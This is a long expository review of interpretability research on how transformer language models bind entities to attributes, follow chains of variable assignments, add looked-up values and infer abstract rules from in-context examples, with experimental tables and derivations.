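Group 4 scores highest because it gets the lexical term plus part of the positional curve centred on the neighbouring group. On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms would point to the same group. If that were group 3, it would get a score of 4.60 and a probability of 93%. With the positional term alone, it would get only 39%, and its two neighbours 21% each. In this example, the positional term locates the right group only roughly, and adding the two pointers makes the answer reliable.

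To fit the real weights, Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched Gemma 2 for every combination of i_P, i_L and i_R in lists of 20 groups. They used 70% of the resulting 8,000 average probability distributions for fitting and the rest for validation and testing. They scored each version of the formula by how closely its distributions matched the model's, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The columns show whether the question asked for the first, second or third entity in a group.

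| Version | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| One exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95. Exact position alone averages 0.44, which is worse than the 0.5 for a uniform guess, because it puts all the probability on one group, while a uniform guess gives some to whichever group the model ranks highest. Replacing the bell curve in the positional term with a single exact position, while keeping the other two terms, lowers the average to 0.85.

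These scores come from patched runs, in which the mechanisms usually point to different groups, so they do not measure how often the model answers ordinary questions correctly. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism agree with the stronger of the other two, the model consistently gave the answer they shared. The model can therefore still answer correctly when the positional signal is weak, as long as another mechanism compensates.

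The formula also leaves out some interactions because it only adds the signals together. A lexical pointer close to the positional one gets stronger and weakens the positional signal, while a lexical pointer close to the reflexive one gets weaker. The formula's high scores suggest that little is lost by omitting these effects.

To test longer texts, Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences, such as "this is a known fact", between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in total. At first the mixture of mechanisms stayed much the same, even with ten times as many tokens. With more filler, the lexical mechanism lost influence, and the positional signal gained some but became more blurred. At 10,000 tokens, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may explain why language models often overlook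 information in the middle of a long text. This fits their measurements, but they did not test whether repairing the signals removes the errors.

### Labels for relations

A group number is also not enough when a text gives several facts about each person. If Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin, then Austin and Berlin both belong to the second person. The group number therefore can't determine which of the two cities answers a question about Jose.

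Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found a second label for this purpose in the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3. In the middle layers, one direction in the vectors tracks the order in which the text introduces the people. Another tracks the order in which it introduces the relations, such as where someone was born or where they live. The two directions form a grid, and Berlin belongs in the cell for the second person and the second relation.

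Dai and colleagues tested whether the model uses this grid by shifting the vectors of answer words such as "Berlin" across it. A word's score was highest when its vector was inside the word's own cell and fell as the vector moved away. Disturbing the vectors along the grid reduced accuracy, while disturbing them in random directions had little or no effect.

These labels record more than word order. When Dai and colleagues shuffled the facts about the second and third person but left the first person's facts in place, the relation labels still largely followed the order in which the relations were introduced. Relations with similar meanings also had similar labels. Such labels could still work after some rewording, but relations with nearly the same meaning might become harder to tell apart. The study used artificial texts and did not identify the heads that write the labels.

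### Positional and symbolic circuits on longer lists

A network that relies on position alone has no second mechanism to correct a bad label. This mattered in a task that Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) used to train small 12-layer transformers in *Seeing to Generalize*. The prompt describes coloured shapes and then assigns each shape an item. For example, it might describe a red circle and a green triangle, then assign item A to the circle and item B to the triangle. The question names only a colour, so if it names red, the network has to find which shape is red and then which item belongs to that shape.

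Buzeta and colleagues first trained the networks on text describing up to eight shapes, then on images of the shapes in place of the written descriptions, and finally on a mix of images and text. No training example had more than eight shapes. On longer lists, given only as text, average accuracy was 37.2% after the first stage and 69.5% after all three.

Patching in the style of Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed that the networks had changed their lookup method. In the final layer, the text-only networks relied almost entirely on position, while the networks with image training relied mainly on content. Buzeta and colleagues call lookup by content symbolic, which corresponds to the lexical mechanism. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) groups the lexical and reflexive mechanisms as semantic and divides the positional share of answers by the semantic share.

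The positional circuit links a colour to a shape by their place in the list, without ever combining red with circle. At the word "red" in the question, the model looks up the earlier "red" and stores its place in the list. At the word "circle" beside item A, it looks up the earlier "circle" and stores its place too. At the end of the prompt, the model picks the item whose stored place matches the one stored at "red". In line with this, Buzeta and colleagues could easily read places from the vectors, but could hardly read a shape's colour from the vector at that shape.

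In the symbolic circuits, the network first copies "red" to the vector at "circle". Some networks then copy the colour to the item too and match it with the colour in the question. Others use the question's colour to find "circle" and then look for the item that goes with it. The image encoder and the random starting weights influenced which version appeared.

Buzeta and colleagues think that images make the networks less likely to use the positional method because a shape can appear anywhere in a picture, so its location gives no information about the answer. But an image also takes up many tokens, so the networks may instead have benefited from training on a wider range of positions. To test this second explanation, Buzeta and colleagues spread the text out with noise tokens that the networks could not attend to.

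| Training | Main mechanism | Accuracy on longer lists |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Positional | 37.2% |
| Text with noise | Mostly positional | 57.5% |
| Text and images | Symbolic | 69.5% |
| Text and images with noise | Symbolic | 83.6% |

The noise raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even though the networks stayed mostly positional, so part of the original failure came from positions they had not been trained on. Image training helped more, and it added about 26 points even when both networks had noise, which suggests that the mechanism matters too. The symbolic networks still made many mistakes on longer lists, so matching by content does not guarantee that a learned circuit works at every length.

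Released models show a similar but smaller difference. Qwen3-VL-8B, which was trained on images, scored 76.0% on a text-only retrieval task, while its base model, Qwen3-8B, scored 62.6%. In three generations of Qwen models, the version trained on images had a higher ratio of symbolic to positional retrieval. In the third generation, the ratio was 2.463 with image training and 1.819 without it. These results are weaker evidence than those from the small networks, because the released versions may differ in more than their training on images.

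### Positional and symbolic attention heads

The difference also shows up in single attention heads. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) call a head positional if it keeps attending to the same places when the tokens change places, and symbolic if its attention follows the tokens. By this definition, a head that matches "second" with "second" is not necessarily positional, because it may find an order label wherever that label sits. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call a mechanism positional because of what the label contains, whereas Urrutia and colleagues classify heads by how they attend.

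They trained 12-layer transformers with one head per layer on two tasks. In the number task, when the network reads a 3, it must retrieve the item three places back. In the letter task, when it reads a pair ending in G, it must find the earlier pair that begins with G. Both tasks can require up to four such steps. Accuracy peaked once the heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. The number task needed positional heads to count back and symbolic heads to preserve the result, while the letter task needed only symbolic heads.

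Urrutia and colleagues then explained why counting back should get harder in longer inputs. Their networks use rotary position encoding, as many language models do. Before comparing a query with a key, the network rotates each by an angle proportional to its position, so the attention score depends partly on how far apart their positions are. In the simplest case, the vectors have two dimensions and rotate around a circle.

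A purely positional head has to tell n places apart by their angles alone. If they share one circle, the two closest can be at most 2π/n apart. The gap between the best score and the second-best score is then at most

1 − cos(2π/n) ≤ 2π²/n²

so doubling the length divides this limit by four. A symbolic head separates the letters instead. With eight letters, neighbouring ones are ω = 2π/8 apart. Position only disturbs the match, by a small angle θ for each place, and the limit for the constructed head is 1 − cos(ω − nθ). With θ = 0.0027, a value from one of the trained networks, the limits are:

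| Length n | Positional head | Symbolic head |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.197 | 0.274 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.130 |

A tiny gap makes it hard for the softmax to give the right position more weight than the others. These are upper limits for heads that Urrutia and colleagues constructed by hand. A low limit means that such a head must have trouble, but a higher limit does not guarantee success.

The trained networks differed as the theory predicts. Urrutia and colleagues lengthened the inputs by adding extra symbols in front of the answer, so the network did not have to look further back than before. On the letter task, accuracy stayed above 90% up to a length of 850, 53 times the original length. On the number task, accuracy barely carried over to longer inputs. But the formula is not accurate enough to predict exact lengths. With the same values, the limit for the symbolic head falls to zero at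 a length of about 291, yet the trained network still worked at much greater lengths.

Urrutia and colleagues also gave one-step versions of both tasks to three models that are no longer current (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7), with reasoning turned off. At a length of 100, all three scored below 10% on the number task and above 65% on the letter task. These scores are consistent with the explanation but don't confirm it, because nobody examined the models' attention heads.

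The two tasks also differ in what they require. Counting back three places requires positional information, which no symbolic head can replace. A model can find what goes with a name by using either position or content, and the evidence favours matching by content on longer lists. The networks of Buzeta and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, because the task stayed the same and the training changed the mechanism.

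## Following a chain of variable assignments

To say what Ann loves, a model has to find one fact in a list. In a chain of assignments, each lookup gives the name to look up next. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so how long a chain it can follow depends on how many lookups it can do per layer.

### Learning to run small programs

Wu and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on only such programs. Each has 16 assignments and a last line such as "#z:", after which the model must give the value of z. The variables are single letters and the values are single digits. The answer is one to four assignments away, with equal numbers of programs for each depth. The remaining lines are distractors, some of which branch off the chain that leads to the answer.

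If the queried chain were usually the longest, a model could succeed by returning the number at the root of the longest chain. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues gave most programs several long chains. The chance of extending a chain was proportional to the cube of its length, so a chain of three was 27 times as likely to grow as a chain of one. The network had 12 layers with eight attention heads each, and it learned from 450,000 programs in three phases:

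| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| 0–800 | about 12% | Outputs a digit, but not the right one more often than chance |
| 1,200–14,000 | 56% | Returns the number on line 1, or sometimes line 2 |
| 34,000–105,400 | 99%, later over 99.9% | Follows the chain |

In the middle phase, the network scored over 90% when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% when it was on line 2. This shortcut of favoring early lines did well because long chains tend to start early in a program. It did worst on chains of one assignment, whose number can be on any line.

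Five more training runs with different random starting weights went through the same phases. In another run, Wu and colleagues left 10% of the variable-number pairings out of the training data. The network learned almost as well, so it had not memorised the pairings.

### One program, layer by layer

Wu and colleagues traced the value through the fully trained network by patching in activations from a program with a different root number. The table shows the path for "b=8, q=b, z=q" and the query "#z:", when b=8 appears after the second line. Head 6.5 is head 5 in layer 6.

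| Layers | Where the 8 is | Binding now available | Heads that move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 6 | At the 8 in "b=8" | b is 8 | None |
| 6–7 | At the b in "q=b" | q is 8 | 6.5 and 7.7 |
| 7–9 | At the q in "z=q", then at the z in "#z:" | z is 8 | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| 11 | At the colon in "#z:" | The network outputs 8 | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

The value travels forward through the program, from the root to the query. Head 8.3 takes part in two of the steps, so the network does not have a separate head for each step.

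For this to work, a position has to hold both a name and a value. Wu and colleagues looked at the last token of each assignment in the chain and found 10 directions in its vector that predict the number and 26 that predict the variable on the left of the line. Swapping only the number directions between programs had the expected effect in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87%. This suggests that the b in "q=b" matches the name b stored at the 8 and fetches the 8. The b's position also stores the name q, so the q in "z=q" can match it and fetch the 8 in turn.

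The network does not seem to keep a table of all variables. Simple classifiers that read the vector at each line break recovered at most 31% of the assigned values, and the complete table in only 9% of cases. But the classifiers read only those vectors, and in the patching experiments the bindings were elsewhere.

The trace is also incomplete for chains of four. In these chains, patching a single position had no effect beyond the second assignment, although the network answers them correctly. The value may travel through several positions at once, so changing one is not enough, but Wu and colleagues do not report testing this.

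### The shortcut that remained

The network never dropped the line-1 shortcut, though the line-2 shortcut faded. When the answer is on line 1 and the chain has two or more assignments, the first layers copy the number to the final colon without following the chain. Patching the colon in these layers changed the answer in over 80% of cases throughout training. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network built its chain-following circuit on top of the line-1 shortcut and uses the circuit to override the shortcut when the answer is elsewhere.

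Wu and colleagues tested the network on programs of 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was on line 2 or later, even in the longest programs, which had room for more distractors than any in training. When the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. The network fails on these programs because it still uses a shortcut that fits only the training length, whereas following the chain of assignments would work at any length.

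Deeper chains, with up to 13 assignments, gave a similar result. Accuracy stayed high unless the answer was on one of the first two lines. The traced circuit doesn't fully explain this, because it moves the value along the chain in layers 6 to 9 at roughly one step per layer, which covers only about four steps. The network must take several steps in one layer or use some other cue. If these programs also had 16 assignments, a chain of 13 left only three lines for distractors. The network would then have had very few wrong numbers to choose from, making its high accuracy weaker evidence that it follows the chain.

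### Moving from the query to the answer

A network can also start from the query and work back. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer transformer with one head per layer on pairs of linked facts. For example, given "Ann → Bea, Dan → Eve, Bea → Cal, Eve → Fay" and a question about Ann, the answer is Cal, and the chain from Dan is a distractor. The actual prompts had five chains.

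After about 400 training steps, the network guessed among the ends of the chains. It did this by adding up every name that appears to the right of an arrow and subtracting every name that appears to the left. Bea and Eve appear on both sides and cancel out, which leaves Cal and Fay. Around step 800, accuracy suddenly rose to almost 100%, and the network now worked like this:

1. In layer 1, each name on the right of an arrow stores the name on the left, so Bea stores Ann and Cal stores Bea.
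2. In layer 2, the query "Ann" finds the position that stores Ann, and copies Bea.
3. In layer 3, it finds the position that stores Bea, and copies Cal.

This mechanism needs k + 1 layers to follow k links. In theory, a transformer can do this with a number of layers that grows logarithmically with k, but the trained model did not learn that solution. To check what caused the sudden rise, Guo and colleagues simulated only the three lookup steps, with one adjustable number for each. The slow early progress disappeared and the sudden rise remained, as expected if the early progress came from guessing and the rise from the lookups.

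Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters also seemed to guess. Adding one distractor chain halved the probability it gave to the right answer. After extra training on 1,000 prompts with one distractor each, it gave the right answer a high probability even with four distractors. The step-by-step mechanism would produce this result, since a lookup by name can work however many other names are present. But Guo and colleagues did not trace the mechanism inside Llama.

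### Short chains in pretrained models

Pretrained models can follow only very short chains when they have to answer without writing out the steps. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (Jin, Deng and Wang, 2026) tested 13 models on programs such as "K = apple, B = K, D = B, print(D)", with three chains in each program. The longest chain on which a model chose the right starting value at least 80% of the time, interpolated between whole numbers, ranged from 1.4 to 3.6 lines. Qwen3-8B scored 83.5% on chains of three lines, 54% on four and 41.5% on five. Guessing would score 33%. Two OLMo 3 models, one with 32 layers and one with 64, both reached about 2.6 lines, so extra layers did not necessarily help.

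Qwen3-8B passes information about which chain a line belongs to from line to line, whereas the network of Wu and colleagues passes the value itself. Jin and colleagues call this passing of chain identity a relay. In Qwen3-8B, the value stays at the root until about layer 32 of 36, when the model copies it to the end of the prompt. The relay stops at the fourth line, and the query can follow only one or two more links by itself, which is not enough for a long chain.

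A very small change extends the relay. Jin and colleagues left all the model's own weights as they were and trained a correction to the vector h at the input of one layer:

h → s·h + BAh

Here s is a number close to 1, A compresses the 4,096 entries of h to 8, and B expands them again. The correction treats each position separately, so it cannot carry information between lines. Applying it at layer 14 raised accuracy on 24-line chains from 15.5% to 99%, even though the correction was trained only on chains of up to 20 lines. Each program had two chains, and an answer counted as correct only if the model ranked the right word above every other word in its vocabulary.

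The relay reached line 5 by layer 16 and line 16 by layer 22. It sometimes advanced three or four lines in a single layer, because the model's own attention heads read from lines several links up the chain. Jin and colleagues then stopped each line from attending to the line that defines its variable. Blocking this attention in layers 14 to 22 reduced accuracy to about chance on chains of 6, 8 and 12 lines, but blocking it in layers 23 to 29, after the relay had finished, left accuracy at 98% or more. Reading several links up is one way to follow a chain with more links than the network has layers. It might also explain how Wu and colleagues' network handled 13 assignments, but they did not look for it.

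To test whether the correction teaches the model the whole skill, Jin and colleagues trained the same kind of correction on earlier versions of OLMo 3. With it, the model could follow chains of only about 1.5 lines after 21 billion tokens of pretraining, but 10.2 lines after 84 billion and 23.7 after 336 billion. Without it, all three versions stayed below two lines. Pretraining must therefore supply much of what the relay needs, even though the model doesn't use it by default.

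The corrected model still does not interpret these programs correctly in general. Its training programs had two chains and listed the first assignment from each chain, then the second from each, and so on. When Jin and colleagues interleaved the two chains at random, accuracy on 24-line programs fell to 76.5%. Adding a third chain reduced accuracy on 16-line programs from 98.5% to 58%. These results are well above the uncorrected model's 17% and 8%, but neither change would affect a program that follows pointers.

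### Adding values after looking them up

The clearest success with new combinations comes from a task that has no chains but requires the network to use what it looks up. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer to add numbers modulo 59. Sums start again from 0 after 58, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Each operand is either a number or one of 12 variables. With b=47 and f=6, the sum b+f appears as "b 47 f 6 + b f =", with padding at random places before the plus sign, and the answer is 53. The network works in three steps:

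1. In layer 1, each assigned number stores the variable in front of it, so 47 stores b and 6 stores f. The equals sign attends to the two operands and stores both names.
2. In layer 2, the equals sign matches its names with those at the numbers. It attends to 47 and 6, and copies both into its own vector, where they add up.
3. The MLP after layer 2 turns this combined vector into the answer, 53.

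If the prompt contains "+ 47 6 =" instead, layer 2 attends directly to the two operands. Exoo and colleagues compared the vectors that the MLP receives and found them nearly identical whenever the numbers to be added were the same, so the MLP can use the same calculation for direct numbers and looked-up values. They also ran the addition part without any lookup, and it was right for 99.94% of the 3,481 pairs of numbers.

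The MLP adds by treating numbers as points on a circle. In a simplified version that Exoo and colleagues use for their theory, a number n becomes the complex number e^(2πijn/59) for each frequency j. Squaring the sum of two such numbers gives

(e^(2πijn/59) + e^(2πijm/59))² = e^(2πij·2n/59) + e^(2πij·2m/59) + 2e^(2πij(n+m)/59)

The last term depends only on n + m. Comparing the result with every possible answer, over all frequencies, gives n + m a score of 2, and 2n and 2m a score of 1 each. For 47 and 6, the answer 53 scores 2, 35 and 12 score 1, and all other answers score 0. Exoo and colleagues show a neuron from the trained MLP that has almost exactly the cosine pattern this method requires.

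### Which combinations were new

Exoo and colleagues removed every form of about 30% of the number pairs from the training data. If 1 + 3 was missing, so were c + 3 with c=1 and 1 + c with c=3. They also never used certain variables as the first operand in training, or certain others as the second. The trained network scored 99.4% on the missing pairs and 99.6% on variables in new positions.

They do not say whether removing 1 + 3 also removed 3 + 1. The MLP receives the same combined vector for both, so if 3 + 1 was still in the training data, 1 + 3 was hardly a new problem. If they removed pairs at random, treating each order separately, about 70% of the missing pairs would still have their reverse in the training data. But a network that failed on the other 30% could not score 99.4%, so it must have solved most of the truly new pairs too.

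The network could add unseen pairs of numbers only if its training data included at least about a quarter of all pairs. To handle sums of two variables, it needed about one training example of such a sum for every five sums without variables.

The network took longest to learn to handle variables in new positions. It learned to add plain numbers within the first 5,000 steps, and its accuracy on sums with variables jumped around step 5,300. Until about step 14,500, though, it still failed when the variable b was in a position where b had never appeared in training. The MLP could already add, but the equals sign attended too weakly to b, so the right number never reached the MLP. In a second run, the same problem affected a different variable, k. Learning to add and to look up variables was therefore not enough until the lookup worked for every variable in every position.

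All the tests used familiar numbers and variables, and each operand needed at most one lookup. Every prompt had 16 tokens, with the operands in the same two positions, which the first layer uses to find them. The experiment is therefore evidence that the model can handle new pairings of known parts, but it did not test longer prompts, new symbols or chains of assignments.

### Why the parts join

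Exoo and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why training connects the lookup to the addition. It starts from a simplified network that can already add and stores the variable names in layer 1. In a sum such as b + 6 with b = 47, layer 2 attends mainly to the 6 and only slightly to the 47.

Because the 6 already reaches the MLP, more attention to the 47 would raise the score of the right answer, 53. Gradient descent changes the weights to reduce the error, so it strengthens this attention. The numbers and the positions of the assignments vary across examples, but the useful number always has the same name stored with it as the equals sign does. So the updates for particular numbers and positions largely average out, while the update for matching names remains.

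After one step of gradient descent, the important new part of the matrix that computes layer 2's attention scores is

Σ nᵥ(nᵥ + p)ᵀ

where nᵥ is the stored name of variable v, p marks the position of the equals sign, and the sum runs over all variables. These vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. If the equals sign stores b, this part gives a score of 2 to a number that also stores b, and 1 to a number that stores any other name. The right number gets the higher score, but the others still get some attention, which further training would have to reduce.

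The proof assumes that each training prompt has only one assignment and that the network's initial predictions are close to uniform. It also requires both the number of possible values and the length of the prompt to be much larger than the number of variables. The experiment had 59 values and 12 variables, but only 16 tokens per prompt, so it does not clearly meet the condition on prompt length. The trained network did learn to add before it learned to look up variables, which fits the argument.

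## Inferring an abstract rule from examples

A program such as "b=8, q=b" states every link outright. Many prompts only give examples, and the model has to work out the rule before it can apply it. Yang and colleagues studied this in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, using prompts like this one:

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

Both complete examples follow the ABA rule, in which the third token repeats the first, so the right answer is "ks". Under the ABB rule, the third token repeats the second, and the answer would be "ixe". The tokens are random and no two examples share any, so nothing the model learned about "ks" in training helps. An ordinary induction head fails too, because it would find an earlier "^" and predict a token that followed it, such as "yi". With two examples, Llama completes 95% of these prompts correctly.

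### Three types of attention heads

Yang and colleagues propose that the model first describes each example in terms of roles, then predicts the role of the missing token, and finally fetches the token with that role. They call the roles, A and B, abstract variables. A different type of head does each job:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, work at the third token of each example. At the second "iac", the query matches the key at the first "iac" because the tokens are the same. The value carries the first token's place in the example instead of its identity. The head therefore writes something like "same as the first" at the third token, which is the role A. In an ABB example it would write B.
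2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, work at the last "^", where the model has to answer. Their queries and keys carry places within an example, so they attend to the third token of each earlier example. Their values carry roles, so they copy A.
3. Retrieval heads, in the later layers, also work at the last "^". The query now carries A and matches the key at "ks", which has that role in the incomplete example. The value carries the token itself, so the head copies "ks".

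The last step treats A as a pointer and dereferences it, much as the transformer that Smolensky and colleagues built by hand uses a field to fetch a symbol.

### The same token in two roles

To find these heads, Yang and colleagues had to separate a token's role from its identity. They built prompts that change one and keep the other (the table leaves out the "^" marks):

| | Original prompt | Other rule | Other query |
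|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | iac ilege iac | ilege iac iac | iac ilege iac |
| Example 2 | ptest yi ptest | yi ptest ptest | ptest yi ptest |
| Incomplete example | ks ixe | ixe ks | ixe ks |
| Rule | ABA | ABB | ABA |
| Right answer | ks | ks | ixe |

In the other-rule prompt, the first example still ends in "iac", but "iac" now has the role B. Suppose a researcher copies a head's output from this prompt into the original. If the output encodes the token, the answer should stay "ks", because that is the answer to both prompts. If it encodes the role, the model should apply ABB to the original query and answer "ixe", which is wrong for both prompts. The other-query prompt has the same rule as the original, so copying an output from it can change "ks" to "ixe" only if that output depends on the actual tokens.

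Causal mediation analysis measures how far each copy moves the model from one answer towards the other. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, its logit. The causal mediation score is

s = [f\*(ixe) − f\*(ks)] − [f(ixe) − f(ks)]

where f is the logit before patching and f\* the logit after it. If the logits of "ks" and "ixe" go from 12 and 7 to 10 and 9, then s = −1 − (−5) = 4. The model would still answer "ks". A high score therefore means that a head pushes towards the new answer, and not necessarily that it can change the answer alone.

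Copying from the other-rule prompt had an effect in the early layers at the third token of each example, and in the middle layers at the last "^". Copying from the other-query prompt had an effect in later layers, also at the last "^". These effects appeared in the order the proposal requires, and relatively few heads produced each effect.

### What the heads attend to and carry

The attention patterns also fit this account. The symbol abstraction heads attended from the third token of an example to the first token under ABA and to the second under ABB. The symbolic induction heads attended from the last "^" to the third tokens of the earlier examples. The retrieval heads attended to "ks" under ABA and "ixe" under ABB.

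Yang and colleagues also compared activations across prompts that combine roles and tokens in different ways. If an activation carries only the role, it should be similar whenever the role is the same, whatever the tokens are. In each cell below, the first number is the correlation between the measured similarities and this pattern. The second is their correlation with the pattern expected if the activation carries only the token.

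| Heads | Queries | Keys | Values | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.30 / 0.41 | 0.62 / 0.22 | 0.67 / 0.17 | 0.56 / 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | separate test | separate test | 0.69 / 0.19 | 0.69 / 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.57 / 0.06 | 0.50 / 0.23 | 0.07 / 0.55 | 0.11 / 0.35 |

Most of this matches the proposal, but the keys of the symbol abstraction heads fit it less well. Under the proposal, they should carry tokens for the queries to match, but they reflect the role more strongly.

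ABA and ABB cannot show whether the queries and keys of the symbolic induction heads represent the place in the example or the role of the preceding token, so Yang and colleagues tested this with four-token rules such as AABA. The queries and keys matched place (0.63 and 0.73) better than the preceding role (0.33 and 0.29). Place is also more useful, because in AABA an A is followed once by another A and once by a B, so knowing that the last token was an A doesn't determine the next one. The heads read the role at the same place in earlier examples. This is a simpler operation than the name "symbolic induction" suggests, and it presumably works only if corresponding tokens are at the same place in each example.

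The outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads still contain some information about the particular tokens. To find out whether they also represent the role in the same way for all tokens, Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these outputs to distinguish the two rules, then tested it on prompts with entirely different tokens. Its accuracy was 98.6% for the symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% for the symbolic induction heads. On prompts that Llama got wrong, the outputs of the symbolic induction heads matched the role pattern less closely (0.49 instead of 0.63). Some of the errors may therefore come from less distinct representations of the roles, although this is only a correlation.

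Yang and colleagues found through ablation that the model needs all three types of head. Removing the highest-scoring heads of any one type quickly brought the probability of the right answer down to zero. When they removed low-scoring heads from the same layers instead, they had to remove almost every head to get the same result. The symbolic induction heads are also largely distinct from ordinary induction heads. Across all heads, the scores for the two behaviours have a correlation of only 0.11.

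Nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families got nearly every answer right with ten examples, and all nine had the three types of heads. Four versions of GPT-2, an older model, did poorly. They had heads that scored highly in the tests for the two later stages, but few or no symbol abstraction heads.

### How examples strengthen the circuit

One example is enough in principle to tell ABA from ABB, because "iac ilege iac" fits only ABA, but smaller models need several. Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters scores 17% on ABA prompts after one example, 93% after four, and 99% after ten. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) found that mostly the same attention heads ranked highest from one example to ten, while their causal mediation scores grew up to eightfold. This suggests that extra examples mainly strengthen the heads already at work rather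 than bring in new ones.

Wessel then copied head outputs from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one example or none. The results for Gemma on the ABA rule were:

| Outputs copied | No examples | One example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 17% |
| Symbolic induction heads | 31% | 71% |
| Symbolic induction heads, from a prompt with different tokens | 23% | 54% |
| Retrieval heads | 18% | 67% |
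| All types available | 56% | 88% |
| Random other heads | 0.5% | 9% |

A prompt with no examples, such as "ks ^ ixe ^", has no rule to follow, so accuracy here is how often the model follows the rule of the prompt that supplied the activations. Given the same two tokens, the model produced "ks" when the activations came from an ABA prompt and "ixe" when they came from an ABB prompt. Symbol abstraction heads are not involved, because there are no third tokens for them to write to.

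The increases from 1% to 56% and from 17% to 88% don't come only from the rule. Both prompts in a pair end with the same query, so the retrieval heads' outputs may already contain the answer. The row with different tokens is a cleaner test, because there the copied outputs can only help through the rule, and they still raised accuracy to 23% and 54%. In Llama 3.1 8B, sharing tokens hardly mattered, and accuracy with one example was 83% either way. In Qwen3-4B, changing the tokens removed about half of the effect. The rule signal therefore depends on the tokens more in some models than in others.

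Another test used a function vector, an average of head outputs that can make a model perform a task without examples. Wessel averaged the outputs of 29 heads over many ABA prompts, multiplied the result by 25 and added it to the residual stream in layer 12. Because the prompts had different tokens, the average could not contain the answer. This raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 1% to 86%. Removing the retrieval heads lowered accuracy to 13%, while removing the symbolic induction heads lowered it only to 65%. The vector can thus replace much of what the symbolic induction heads contribute, but the model still needs the retrieval heads to turn a rule into a token.

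At its original strength, the vector raised accuracy only to 2%, so this experiment shows what the later heads can do with an unusually strong signal. A program that compared the tokens would get ABA right after one example, but Gemma does badly. The experiment suggests that Gemma has heads that can apply the rule, but that one example activates them too weakly to determine the answer reliably.

### Training data that separates roles from tokens

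Pretrained models are trained on too many kinds of text for researchers to tell what made these heads develop. So in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Melody Li and Taylor Webb trained networks from scratch. Each prompt had one example and a query of two tokens, with nothing in between. The standard network was a 12-layer transformer the size of the smallest GPT-2, and three heads in its first layer behaved like the symbol abstraction heads in Llama.

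To measure how far a network represents roles independently of tokens, Li and Webb swapped the roles by arithmetic. They averaged the residual stream at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts to get a vector e_A, and over 1,000 ABB prompts to get e_B. The two sets of prompts used the same tokens, so the averages differ only because of the rule. On a new ABA prompt they changed the vector z at the third token to

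z − e_A + e_B

in every layer, and did the reverse on ABB prompts. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gives exactly the answer that the other rule requires. A high rate means that one change works for all tokens. Li and Webb measured it when a network first reached 95% accuracy, and it increased with all four kinds of diversity in the training data:

| What varied | Low diversity | High diversity |
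|---|---|---|
| Training examples | near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
| Share of tokens with only one role | near 0% when all had one role | 98% when none did |
| Vocabulary | 0% with 50 tokens | close to 100% with 500 or more |
| Number of rules | 5% with 2 rules | 95% with 10 rules |

Some of these comparisons are weaker evidence than others. The networks trained on only 200 examples failed on new prompts, so their flip rate may be low only because they memorised the examples. The ten rules were patterns of five tokens, such as ABCBA, and the two rules were patterns of three, so that comparison changed the pattern length as well as the number of rules.

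The number of possible examples may explain part of the effect of vocabulary size. With 50 tokens, there are 50 × 49 ordered pairs and two rules, which makes 4,900 possible examples. Each would appear about 400 times in 2 million training prompts, so a network could memorize the rule for each example separately. With 10,000 tokens, there are about 200 million possible examples and at most 1% of them can appear in training, so comparing the tokens is a much better strategy than memorizing examples.

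The share of tokens with only one role, which Li and Webb call the role-token bias, gives the clearest test because the networks did well on ordinary test prompts in every condition. At 100%, half of the tokens appeared only as A in training and the other half only as B. The third token alone then reveals the rule, so a network can learn "if the third token is a B token, answer with the second token of the query". This shortcut gives the right answer on every prompt like those in training without comparing any two tokens.

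The reversed-role test detects this shortcut by swapping the tokens' roles, so that tokens that had always been A now appear as B and vice versa. The swap should not affect a network that compares tokens, but a network that relies on the shortcut picks the wrong token of the query every time. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, networks trained without bias passed this test and networks trained with full bias failed it. With larger vocabularies, networks passed at every level of bias. A large vocabulary can therefore lead a network to learn the rule even when the training data would also allow the shortcut.

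This is a small compositional distribution shift, and ordinary test accuracy could not predict which networks would handle it.

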